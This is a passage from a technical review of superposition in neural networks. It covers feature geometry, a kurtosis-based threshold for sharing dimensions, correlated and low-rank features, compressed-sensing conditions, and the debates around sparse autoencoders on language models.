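- **Pentagon:** they are 1, twice 0.095 and twice 0.655, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

The shares needn't be equal. If two opposite directions have lengths 1 and 0.5, their dimensionalities are 0.8 and 0.2. The dimensionalities always add up to at most m.

Dimensionality describes only the features' directions. As Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify a readout or its accuracy. In the unreadable code h = f₁ + f₂, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2, the same as in an opposite pair.

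The most detailed run had 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As p fell, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of p. Values for individual features clustered at fractions including 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5, as well as 3/4 for four features at the corners of a tetrahedron.

Networks often combined small arrangements of features, each in its own orthogonal subspace. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, for a total of 3, the number of available dimensions. Because the subspaces are orthogonal, features in the triangle don't interfere with those in the pair.

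Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be too neat to hold for networks in general. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later found that the geometry often became cleaner with more features to fit into the space and with longer training.

### A rule based on kurtosis

The phase diagrams show a boundary but don't explain why sharing dimensions starts to help. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a related network whose best allocation of dimensions can be calculated exactly. The network is trained to compute a single number, the sum of vᵢfᵢ² over all features, rather than to reconstruct its input. Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ is its importance. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the sum of the neurons' values and a bias. The network has fewer neurons than features.

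If one neuron serves two features with weights a and b, it computes

(af₁ + bf₂)² = a²f₁² + b²f₂² + 2abf₁f₂.

The target contains no f₁f₂, so the last term is an error. But if both features are rare, f₁f₂ is almost always zero, which makes the error from sharing smaller relative to the error from getting the squares wrong.

The relevant measure of rarity is kurtosis, which compares a variable's fourth power with its variance. For a feature with mean μ it is

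K = average of (f − μ)⁴ / variance².

Kurtosis is high when a variable usually stays near its mean and occasionally moves far from it. A normal variable has a kurtosis of 3. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, all with the same distribution, Scherlis and colleagues show that the average squared error is

(K − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the last sum again covers all pairs of different features, counted in both orders. Two features with importance 1 and a single neuron are enough to find the threshold.

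1. The error is (K − 1)[(1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)²] + 4a²b².
2. Keeping only the first feature means a = 1 and b = 0, which costs K − 1.
3. If the features share equally, the best choice is a² = b² = (K − 1)/(K + 1), which costs 4(K − 1)/(K + 1).
4. Sharing is cheaper when 4/(K + 1) is below 1, so K must exceed 3.

At K = 9, the formula gives 3.2 for sharing and 8 for dropping a feature. At K = 2, it gives 1.33 for sharing and 1 for dropping. At K = 3, the formula is twice the loss of the linear network with two features in one dimension, and every split with a² + b² = 1 is again equally good.

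With more features, the network should divide its dimensions according to how much each feature benefits from more space. Above a kurtosis of 3, each extra fraction of a dimension given to a feature helps less than the last, so it can be better for features to share dimensions. At the best allocation, a little more space would bring the same benefit to every feature that shares dimensions. Below 3, each extra fraction helps more than the last, so a feature should get a whole dimension or nothing.

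Even above the threshold, only features of similar importance should share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues show that the most important sharing feature can be at most (K − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one, which is four times at K = 9. More important features should each have their own dimension, and the network should drop less important ones.

A feature that is 1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and otherwise 0 has a mean of 0. Its variance and average fourth power are both p, so its kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3.

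An on–off feature has mean p, so it has to be centred first by subtracting p. Writing q for its variance, p(1 − p), the average fourth power after centring is q(1 − 3q), so

K = q(1 − 3q)/q² = 1/q − 3.

This exceeds 3 when q is below 1/6, which means p is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79. A feature that is nearly always on also qualifies, because being off is then the rare event.

A feature's kurtosis, K, depends on how its active values are distributed as well as on how often it is active. If those values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, K is 1.8/p, and the threshold for sharing rises to p = 0.6. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 0, K is 3/p, and sharing can help at any p below 1.

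### Why the threshold isn't universal

The kurtosis threshold of 3 comes from squaring the neurons' inputs and measuring the error of one summed output. A different network can have a different threshold or none. For example, an on–off feature with p = 0.3 has a kurtosis of only 1.76, well below 3, but sharing still gives a lower error in the ReLU reconstruction network. An opposite pair of such features has a total error of 2p² = 0.18, while dropping one and supplying its average gives an error of 0.21. In the linear network, sharing never beats the best dedicated code, however high the kurtosis.

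Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with squared, ReLU and GELU activations (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU). In their own model, the charts had the same general shape for all three activations, with abrupt changes when features were common and gradual sharing when they were rare. In the reconstruction networks, features shared dimensions over a wider range of conditions, and many stayed at a dimensionality near 1/2. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

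The geometry also differs. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large, broadly overlapping group, so each neuron mixes many of them under any rotation of the axes. The reconstruction networks form small separate groups, so a suitable rotation can leave each neuron with only a few features.

### What training actually reaches

These formulas give the allocation with the lowest loss. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, so it can end at one with higher loss.

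Elhage and colleagues studied the pentagon by training networks with five equally important features in two dimensions. They set p = 0.05 for four of the features and varied how often the fifth was active. The other directions moved away from the fifth when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed from the pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature dropped. But training had difficulty moving between the two arrangements, and many networks ended up in the worse one.

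Elhage and colleagues deliberately left some of these failures out of their published charts. For each point in the two-feature phase diagram, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For the networks with five ReLU neurons in the middle, they trained 1,000 at each setting and showed only the best. Typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but these methods are better for finding what the optimum looks like than for measuring how often training reaches it.

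McGrath's exact calculation shows why training can fail even with two features. For some combinations of p and importance, the loss has two different low points, not counting mirror images, and training can stop at either one. Near a phase change, training can reach the better low point from far fewer starting weights than the worse one. McGrath suggests that this might also explain why the dimensionalities of features were seen to jump between fixed values during training and sometimes swap places. Each jump came with a sudden drop in the loss.

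Changes to training can also affect whether features share neurons when there are enough neurons to keep them separate. In another comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report that they made small networks monosemantic, with one feature per neuron, by providing enough neurons to avoid sharing and changing the starting weights and the training method. In some limits this had no apparent downside. Extra neurons alone don't guarantee such a solution, as the work on incidental polysemanticity also found.

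Other researchers, at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, have repeated the basic experiments and reproduced results including the increase in sharing as features become rarer. The trend is well established in these small networks, although the exact boundaries depend on the task, the activation function and the optimization method.

### Unequal frequencies and weight decay

In most of the original runs, all features were equally rare and differed only in importance. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* replaces unequal importance with unequal frequency. The network is almost the same, but the feature ranked i is active with probability pᵢ, which falls with i, for example in proportion to 1/i^α. A larger α concentrates the activity in fewer features.

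The study also varies weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A negative setting instead pulls the length of each feature's direction towards 1. With 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, high weight decay left roughly as many directions longer than 1/2 as there were dimensions. The study calls this weak superposition. Low or negative weight decay made nearly all the directions longer than 1/2, which it calls strong superposition. Weight decay had this effect for many values of α. So although sparsity makes sharing dimensions worthwhile, two networks trained on the same data can differ greatly in how much they share.

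Networks with more superposition had lower loss at the same width, so heavy weight decay was keeping networks from better solutions. Negative weight decay, however, lengthens directions whether or not this makes their features easier to read. Counting long directions therefore overestimates the number of usable features, and the lower loss is stronger evidence that the extra features help.

The two regimes also respond differently to extra dimensions. Under weak superposition, most of the loss comes from features that the network has left out, and it is roughly

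(4/3) × the sum of pᵢ over the dropped features.

The factor 4/3 is the average square of an active value, which in this study lies between 0 and 2. If a network represents exactly the m most frequent features and α is above 1, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α − 1). With α = 1.5, doubling m cuts the loss by about 29%.

Under strong superposition, most of the loss comes from interference instead. The squared overlap between many well-spread directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/m, so doubling m halves the loss. This held for feature frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly or as a power of rank. For a power of rank with exponent α, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m raised to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). When α is above 1.5, rare features with larger overlaps seem to dominate the loss. The study reports this rule as an observation and has no exact prediction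 of where the change occurs. It also compares the 1/m pattern with language models, whose features aren't known in advance.

A separate test varied the average number of active features. At a given degree of superposition, the loss rose roughly in proportion to that number, but it still fell at the same rate as m grew. The inputs were all sparse, so the test doesn't show that superposition survives dense ones. It used 1,000 features with α = 1, and since the most frequent feature can't have a probability above 1, at most about 7.5 features (less than 1%) can be active on average.

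### Does the abrupt change persist with several experts?

Chaudhari and colleagues repeated the phase-diagram experiment with mixtures of experts, using two features in one dimension, three features in one dimension, and three features in two dimensions. A router sent each input to a single expert. For each combination of p and importance, they trained ten networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

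The networks with only one expert reproduced the abrupt change. With two or more, the boundaries mostly became gradual transitions. One expert often specialised in the most important feature, and the others shared less than the ordinary network did. In several cases, neighbouring settings with p between about 0.3 and 0.5 also produced a mixture of dropped, shared and dedicated features with no clear boundary.

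A small example shows how routing can have this effect. In networks with two features, three experts and one dimension per expert, the loss was 0.08 when all inputs went to one expert. It was 0.025 when one expert handled inputs with just the first feature active, another handled those with just the second, and the third handled those with both. With this routing, the first feature is always active in the first expert's inputs and the second never is, whatever p is in the data as a whole.

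Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that neither sparsity nor importance causes an abrupt change in these models. Their evidence for gradual change is weaker than the evidence for sharp boundaries in ordinary networks, because they judged it from the charts and the experts were less stable in training. Picking the best of ten runs at each setting can blur a boundary that is sharp at the optimum if the runs settle on different solutions with similar losses. These comparisons also kept the size of the active expert fixed, so networks with more experts had more weights in total. In a separate comparison with equal total weights, using 100 features and 20 dimensions, the ordinary network had a lower loss at every value of p, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

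## Correlated features and the limits of the sparsity condition

Most of the results so far assume that features occur independently, or that any k of them can occur together. Neither assumption holds for real features. A text that mentions Wimbledon probably also mentions tennis, and a photograph of a kitchen almost never contains a whale. When features are correlated, p and k alone do not determine how much the features interfere.

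### Features that exclude or accompany one another

The opposite pair, h = f₁ − f₂, makes this easy to see. Its ReLU readout is wrong only when both on–off features are active, so for each feature

R² = 1 − P(both active) / (p(1 − p)).

| p for each feature | How the two features occur | P(both active) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Independently | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | Together half the time that either one occurs | 0.0067 | 0.33 |
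| 0.5 | Independently | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Never together | 0 | 1 |

In this code, sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for two features to share a dimension well. If the features never occur together, they can share it perfectly, even when one or the other is present on every input. But if they tend to occur together, they share it badly, even when each is present on only one input in a hundred.

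In the last row, even a linear readout works. Exactly one feature is active on every input, so h is either 1 or −1, and (1 + h)/2 gives f₁. For features that never occur together, the best linear readout has an R² of 1/(2(1 − p)), which rises from 0.505 at p = 0.01 to 1 at p = 0.5, so these features are easier to read linearly when they are more common.

At the other extreme, two features always occur together with the same value, so one dimension is enough to represent both. The code h = f₁ + f₂ could not be decoded when the features were independent, but here h equals 2f₁, and halving it gives both values.

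Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of features that were always active together but had independent values. With two pairs in two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles. When the members of each pair never occurred together, it put them in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs, there was no room for right angles, and the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side.

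As p rose from about 0.05 to about 0.25, the three pairs collapsed one after another. For a collapsed pair, the network kept the sum, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference, (a − b)/√2. The resulting average squared error is p/12, compared with p/3 for dropping one of the features and reporting zero. When p was above about 0.5, the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the combinations of features that vary most. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with PCA better for strongly correlated features and superposition better for sparse ones.

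Groups of features can also share a set of dimensions. In another of these experiments, a model had to represent two sets of three features in three dimensions, and the members of each set were always active together. Training tended to produce an octahedron, in which each feature pointed opposite a member of the other set. When only one set is active, a ReLU readout recovers all three values exactly. The layer then has as many active features as dimensions, far more than random directions would allow. If the two sets were never active together, each could be active on half of all inputs without any error.

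### When interference helps

In these examples the network avoids interference or removes it with a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues describe a different possibility, in which interference from correlated features adds to the signal. They call it constructive interference.

Suppose twelve features stand for the months, spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, and every text has a season, φ, which is also an angle. The value of month k is 1 + cos(θₖ − φ), where θₖ is the month's own angle. At least eleven of the twelve features are nonzero on every input. Yet two dimensions are enough, with the directions

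wₖ = (cos θₖ, sin θₖ) / √6.

The dot product of wₖ with h is exactly cos(θₖ − φ), and adding a bias of 1 gives the correct value. If the season is centred on January, January's value is 2, which is 1 above its average. January's own contribution accounts for only a sixth of that difference. The other eleven months supply the rest, because their values are correlated with January's.

The same thing works for any features whose covariance matrix, C, has a low enough rank, r. C shows how each pair of features varies together, and r is the number of independent ways in which the features vary.

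1. For any fixed list of weights u, the weighted sum u · f has variance uᵀCu. If C has rank r, there are n − r independent choices of u for which this variance is zero, so each of those sums has the same value on every input.
2. These fixed sums leave the features only r ways to vary. We can write f = μ + Us, where μ is the list of average values, U has r orthonormal columns that never change, and s is a list of r numbers that does change.
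3. The activation vector is h = Wf = Wμ + WUs. If r is no greater than m, the network can use the columns of U as the rows of W and leave any spare dimensions empty. Then WUs contains the numbers in s unchanged.
4. Subtracting the constant Wμ gives s, and μ + Us gives back every feature. Each step is linear.

Nothing here limits p or k, so all n features can be active at once. Feature i itself contributes ‖wᵢ‖² times its deviation from its average to its reading, and interference contributes the other 1 − ‖wᵢ‖² times that deviation. The squared lengths add up to r, so with 10,000 features of rank 1,000, interference contributes nine tenths of the reading, averaged over the features.

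### From a circle to opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues tested whether networks learn such codes by training them on twelve on–off features, one for each month, arranged in a circle. Each input has a random angle, and months closer to that angle are more likely to be active. With the default settings they list, the probability is about 95% for the nearest month and 0.1% for the opposite one, and about 4.3 months are active on average.

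A network without a ReLU learned the top m principal components, as theory predicts. The network with a ReLU also arranged the months in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. It used opposite pairs when it had six to ten dimensions, and represented each month in its own direction when it had twelve.

The change at six makes sense because six dimensions have room for exactly six opposite pairs. With the default settings, months half a year apart are both active on only about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if the months were independent. The features were equally common throughout, so the change in arrangement depended on the layer's width.

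### Ten thousand words

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used their lists of 10,000 Wikipedia words. Each list covered a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from the WikiText-103 collection and left out words such as "the". This produced about 1.6 million training examples. They used the same network as in the experiments on independent features, ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, the same circle that PCA finds in the word counts. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and such correlations are enough to produce the order. The direction for "Christmas" lay on the same side as December's, so December contributed to the value read out for "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to that value nearly cancelled.

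The reading of a word can depend heavily on context. For example, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² values above 0.5 in ordinary text, but close to zero when each word was the only one present. Constructive interference improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation examples that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU filtered out the interference, preventing a false positive.

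Because the network's reading of a word depends partly on its neighbours, "Christmas" on its own gets a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1. The network will therefore tend to miss words in unusual contexts. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed sensible clusters by subject, so a cluster of related directions isn't evidence that the individual features are readable.

Narrow layers encouraged such clusters. The clusters were distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but returned at 800 when the researchers added weight decay. This is likely because weight decay penalizes the squared lengths of the feature directions, which add up to m in a code based on m principal components but to n if each of n features has a direction of length 1. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals are 800 and 10,000. Prieto and colleagues judged the clusters mainly from two-dimensional maps, and they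 don't have a full theory of which mechanism a network will use.

Their most direct evidence against a simple sparsity rule comes from varying the amount of text in each example. Longer texts contained more active words, but fewer principal components explained 95% of the variation, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output. The readout comparison measures agreement with the network's reconstruction, which may be wrong, so it doesn't show that longer texts were easier to read accurately.

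The clusters and circles also appeared with a different collection of web text and in a small transformer trained to identify which words had already occurred. Both tasks still reward the network for retaining information about individual words.

### Presence-coding and value-coding

Some networks learn circles even though the items on them are uncorrelated. To explain these circles, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a latitude. A latitude is never absent the way a word can be, so it makes little sense to ask whether it's sparse.

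In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations that could have placed neighbouring cities together. A linear readout fitted on some cities nevertheless predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the part of the representation that held the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%.

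The map contains a thousand cities, but the network needs only two numbers for each, so calling this a thousand features in superposition in two dimensions would be misleading. Similarly, networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, store a sine and a cosine because they use them in the calculation.

The formal definitions don't separate the two kinds completely. Under them, a property is presence-coding if it can be identified by taking the largest of several linear readings. Every city on the map meets this condition, because the city x nearest to a point h is also the one with the largest value of x · h − ‖x‖²/2. Prieto and colleagues suggest a more useful test, whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together, which the months in Wikipedia pass and the cities fail.

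This partly answers Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, which argues that superposition can't explain why the days of the week lie in order on a circle because, in that theory, the positions of directions matter only insofar as they reflect correlations between features. Those correlations are enough to explain the arrangement of the months, but not the map of cities, whose arrangement comes from the task.

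### Is this superposition?

Prieto and colleagues' definition requires overlapping directions and a readout that recovers the features, so PCA on low-rank data counts as linear superposition. The twelve months, represented in a plane, also meet the stricter requirement of more features than dimensions, so WᵀW isn't invertible.

The best argument against calling this superposition is that the layer does nothing beyond ordinary compression. Two numbers determine all twelve values, and the layer stores two numbers. Elhage and colleagues introduced superposition as a way to compress more than a linear model could, whereas PCA is what the best linear model does. Counting features this way also leads to an absurd result, because a linear readout can recover x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and so on from a layer that stores x and y. If each of these counts as a feature, a two-dimensional layer can have any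 amount of superposition.

The best argument for counting correlated features as superposition is that features are properties of the input, and January and December are different properties however closely they are correlated. Because correlated features overlap, editing the network by adding the December direction also changes the reading for "Christmas". If a new text breaks the usual correlations, the interference that used to help causes errors. The trained networks also have no clean boundary between using constructive interference and using a ReLU, since a single word can rely on both.

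*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this dispute by naming two kinds of interference. Interference is "incidental" when features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and "structural" when they share them because they are related. An interpreter would want to undo incidental sharing but preserve the relationships in structural sharing. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) defines superposition more broadly, as any linear projection to fewer dimensions, whether or not the features are readable. But it assumes that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which rules out low-rank data.

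Having few degrees of freedom does not by itself rule out superposition, because sparse data have few of them too. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) uses a measure called information dimension. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes a continuous range of values, it equals the probability that the feature is active. A hundred thousand independent features, each active with probability 0.0001, therefore have a total information dimension of only 10, and could still be in superposition in 1,000 dimensions.

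It seems best to distinguish the two cases by whether the values always vary in the same few directions. In low-rank data they do, so one linear readout works for every input. In sparse data, different inputs activate different features, and the readout must identify which ones. A low-rank code has the geometry of superposition, which matters to anyone interpreting or editing its directions, but it doesn't let a layer hold more independently varying quantities than it has dimensions.

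### A more general condition

Sparse codes and low-rank codes both depend on the fact that many combinations of feature values never occur, or almost never do. Call a list of feature values allowed if it can occur. Some readout can recover every allowed list exactly if no two of them produce the same activation vector. To cope with noise, there must also be a positive number α such that

‖W(f − f′)‖ ≥ α‖f − f′‖

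for every two allowed lists f and f′. If noise moves h by at most δ, a readout that chooses the allowed list with the nearest activation vector is then wrong by at most 2δ/α.

*Sub-Nyquist Sampling* (2011) gives this kind of condition for signals that lie in a union of subspaces. Sparsity is a special case, with one k-dimensional subspace for each set of k features that can be active together (*Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces*, 2009). Low-rank data, once centred, lie in a single r-dimensional subspace.

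The number of subspaces and their dimension contribute separately to the cost. Suppose there are L subspaces with k dimensions each. According to a theorem in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (2008), random directions very probably keep the squared length of every allowed list within a fraction δ of its original value if m is at least a constant times

(ln(2L) + k ln(12/δ)) / δ²,

plus a term that depends on the acceptable chance of failure. Applying this to differences between allowed lists, as recovery requires, at most doubles both terms in the bracket.

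With a million features, any 20 of which can be active, ln(2L) is about 235. The other term, for the 20 values themselves, is about 64 when δ = 0.5. If the 20 active features always form one of 1,000 known groups, ln(2L) falls to 7.6 and the total falls from 299 to 71, but the term for the values doesn't change. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) makes the same point about structured sparsity, which reduces the number of measurements needed to find the active features but not the number needed to recover their values.

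The general condition is therefore weaker than sparsity when features move together, exclude one another or occur in a limited set of groups. It is no weaker in the following cases:

- **Independent features.** If any selection of features can occur, a code can benefit only from how rarely most selections do. For on–off features this means that p has to be close to 0 or 1.
- **Many independent values at once.** Knowing which features are active doesn't help if more than m of them have values that vary independently, because a readout with ordinary precision can't recover more than m such values from m dimensions.

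Having few combinations isn't enough either, because the directions have to suit the combinations that occur. If the only scenes that occur are "cat and dog" and "car and tree", the four-neuron code that gave both pairs the pattern 1111 still can't distinguish them.

The sparsity condition also does not guarantee that a simple readout will work. A linear readout can recover every feature exactly only if the features' covariance matrix has rank at most m. When the rank is higher, the smallest possible total squared error is the variance outside the top m principal components. For independent features with equal variance, this error is n − m times the variance of one feature.

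Low-rank and sparse codes also fail on different inputs. A sparse code is most reliable when one feature is active and breaks down when too many are. The circle of months can recover all twelve values when they follow the seasonal pattern, but not when only January is active. If January has the value 1 and every other month is zero, the twelve readings all lie between 0.83 and 1.17, although eleven of them should be zero.

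## Whether language models meet the conditions

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so n, p and k are unknown, although the number of dimensions, m, is known. The two things to find out are whether only a few of the model's features are active at a time and whether a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

Sparse features and superposition can each occur without the other. A layer with 2,304 dimensions that represents 1,000 rare features has sparse features but no need for superposition. Features for the twelve months of the year, represented in a plane by season, outnumber its two dimensions, although nearly all of them are active on every input. Evidence that features are sparse is therefore not by itself evidence for superposition, and evidence for superposition doesn't show that sparsity makes it possible.

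### Word senses and small groups of neurons

The earliest evidence came from word embeddings. The word "tie" has a single vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and four colleagues argued that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses. They used sparse coding to recover the sense vectors, describing each 300-dimensional word vector as a sum of at most five elements from a shared list of 2,000. The elements for "tie" included one for clothing and another for sports results.

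The elements outnumber the dimensions, and each word uses at most 0.25% of the elements. But the researchers chose both the number of elements and this limit because they gave good results, so neither is a measured property of the embedding.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons of language models with sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use only a few neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes the results as evidence that small sets of neurons hold low-level linguistic features in superposition. The probes show that features share neurons, but features also share neurons in a rotated code, and testing a limited set of properties can't show that a layer has more features than dimensions.

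### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs a property to look for. Sparse autoencoders, now the most common tool for finding features, don't. They work as follows.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and record the activation vector h for every token, which is a word or part of a word. They usually record it in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output.
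2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Eh + b). The entries of z are called latents. Each latent is a weighted sum of the entries of h, plus a bias, followed by a ReLU.
3. A decoder multiplies each latent by a direction of its own and adds the results. The reconstruction is ĥ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the latents' directions and c is a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.
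5. Researchers read the texts on which a latent is most active and guess which property it stands for.

Apart from the constant, the decoder has the form h = Wf, with latents in place of feature values. Several newer versions replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each token. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so the number can differ between tokens.

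Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and 131,072 latents for Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096. Both dictionaries have 32 latents per dimension. The average number of active latents ranged from 80 to 320 per token, or 0.11% to 0.43% of the Gemma dictionary. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, trained smaller dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents on the same Gemma model.

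Interference depends on k/m, so it can be large even when these percentages are small. If the 73,728 latents were features with random directions, and the active ones all had the value 1, a threshold of 0.5 would give about 270 false alarms per token with 80 active and about 6,600 with 320 active. Real directions aren't random and real values aren't equal, so these figures don't predict how Gemma behaves.

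### The circularity objection

A more serious problem is that researchers choose both the total number of latents and how many are active for each token. An autoencoder set to keep 80 latents active will describe each token with about 80 latents, whether the model uses 80 features or 800. Finding that a large, sparse dictionary describes a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model's own features are numerous or sparse.

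Training can even favor a description that is sparser than the true one. Suppose a layer represents "begins with S" along w₁ and "is the word *short*" along w₂, where the two directions are orthogonal and the second feature is active only when the first is. On the word "short", h = w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with the two true directions needs two latents with value 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with the directions w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 needs only one latent with value 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstruct every input exactly, so the penalty favors the second dictionary, even though its latent for "begins with S" does not activate on "short".

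Shi and colleagues report that David Chanin and colleagues, who named this problem absorption, found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter, and removing that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter.

The number of latents can be equally misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

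Peng and colleagues' theorem that a sufficiently sparse description is essentially unique would answer much of the objection. But the theorem assumes that h = Wf holds exactly, and autoencoders leave a substantial error.

A better reply is that sparse dictionaries don't describe all data equally well. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). On activations from GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents cut the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by about 16% (a power-law exponent of −0.26). On random normal data with the same number of dimensions, doubling cut it by only about 3% (an exponent of about −0.04). So the model's activations contain structure that extra latents can capture. Sparse features would explain this, but clusters of similar activations might too.

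### Nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores depend on an autoencoder having learned the right directions. They began with artificial data that had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, three of the four types reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover nearly all of them.

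When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% of the features and the other types found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Language models surely have many rare features, so this result is more worrying.

They then trained autoencoders on real language models with one part held at or near its random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions never changed. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These constrained autoencoders did surprisingly well:

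- **Reconstruction:** with 160 active latents, a fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance. The version with limited movement explained 79%, and the version with fixed directions 58%.
- **Descriptions:** a language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second one used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Accuracy was 90% for trained directions and 88% for directions with limited movement.
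- **Detecting a concept with one latent:** with 225 active latents, trained and fixed directions both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50.
- **Editing a fact:** one test changes the country a model assigns to Paris without changing the language it says people speak there. Trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, the version with limited movement did as well or better, and fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

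The result for fixed directions supports the circularity objection most directly, because a sparse combination of arbitrary directions can approximate almost any vector fairly well. For example, given a random vector in 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 random directions, one can add up the 160 directions that have the largest dot products with the vector and scale the sum to fit. The scaled sum accounts for about 41% of the vector's squared length. A moderately good sparse reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about a model's features.

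The version with limited movement is less damaging than it sounds, because its latents could still learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a dot product of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02. The scores mainly fail to distinguish a rough match from a good one.

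Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and don't reject the method. Shi and colleagues reply that a score that doesn't depend on the learned directions can't establish what the model represents. They also note that tests that use a few latents to control a specific task do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones.

Work on artificial data suggests that better reconstruction alone won't solve the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types of autoencoder on their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time and realistic correlations between them. None recovered the features perfectly. Autoencoders based on matching pursuit, the method that gave Vompa the best reconstructions, improved their reconstructions by fitting the interference without learning the true features.

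### Latents that are active on many tokens

Even autoencoders trained to be sparse produce some latents that are active much of the time. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To find out whether training creates these latents, they removed every direction the dense latents used from Gemma-2-2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

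Some dense latents have a clear purpose. One group tracks how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Another affects how spread out the model's predictions are. In the last layers, some raise or lower the scores of all tokens that begin with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues found 21 of these in one late layer, about a fifth of its dense latents. The layer therefore has roughly a hundred dense latents, which together add at least ten active latents per token.

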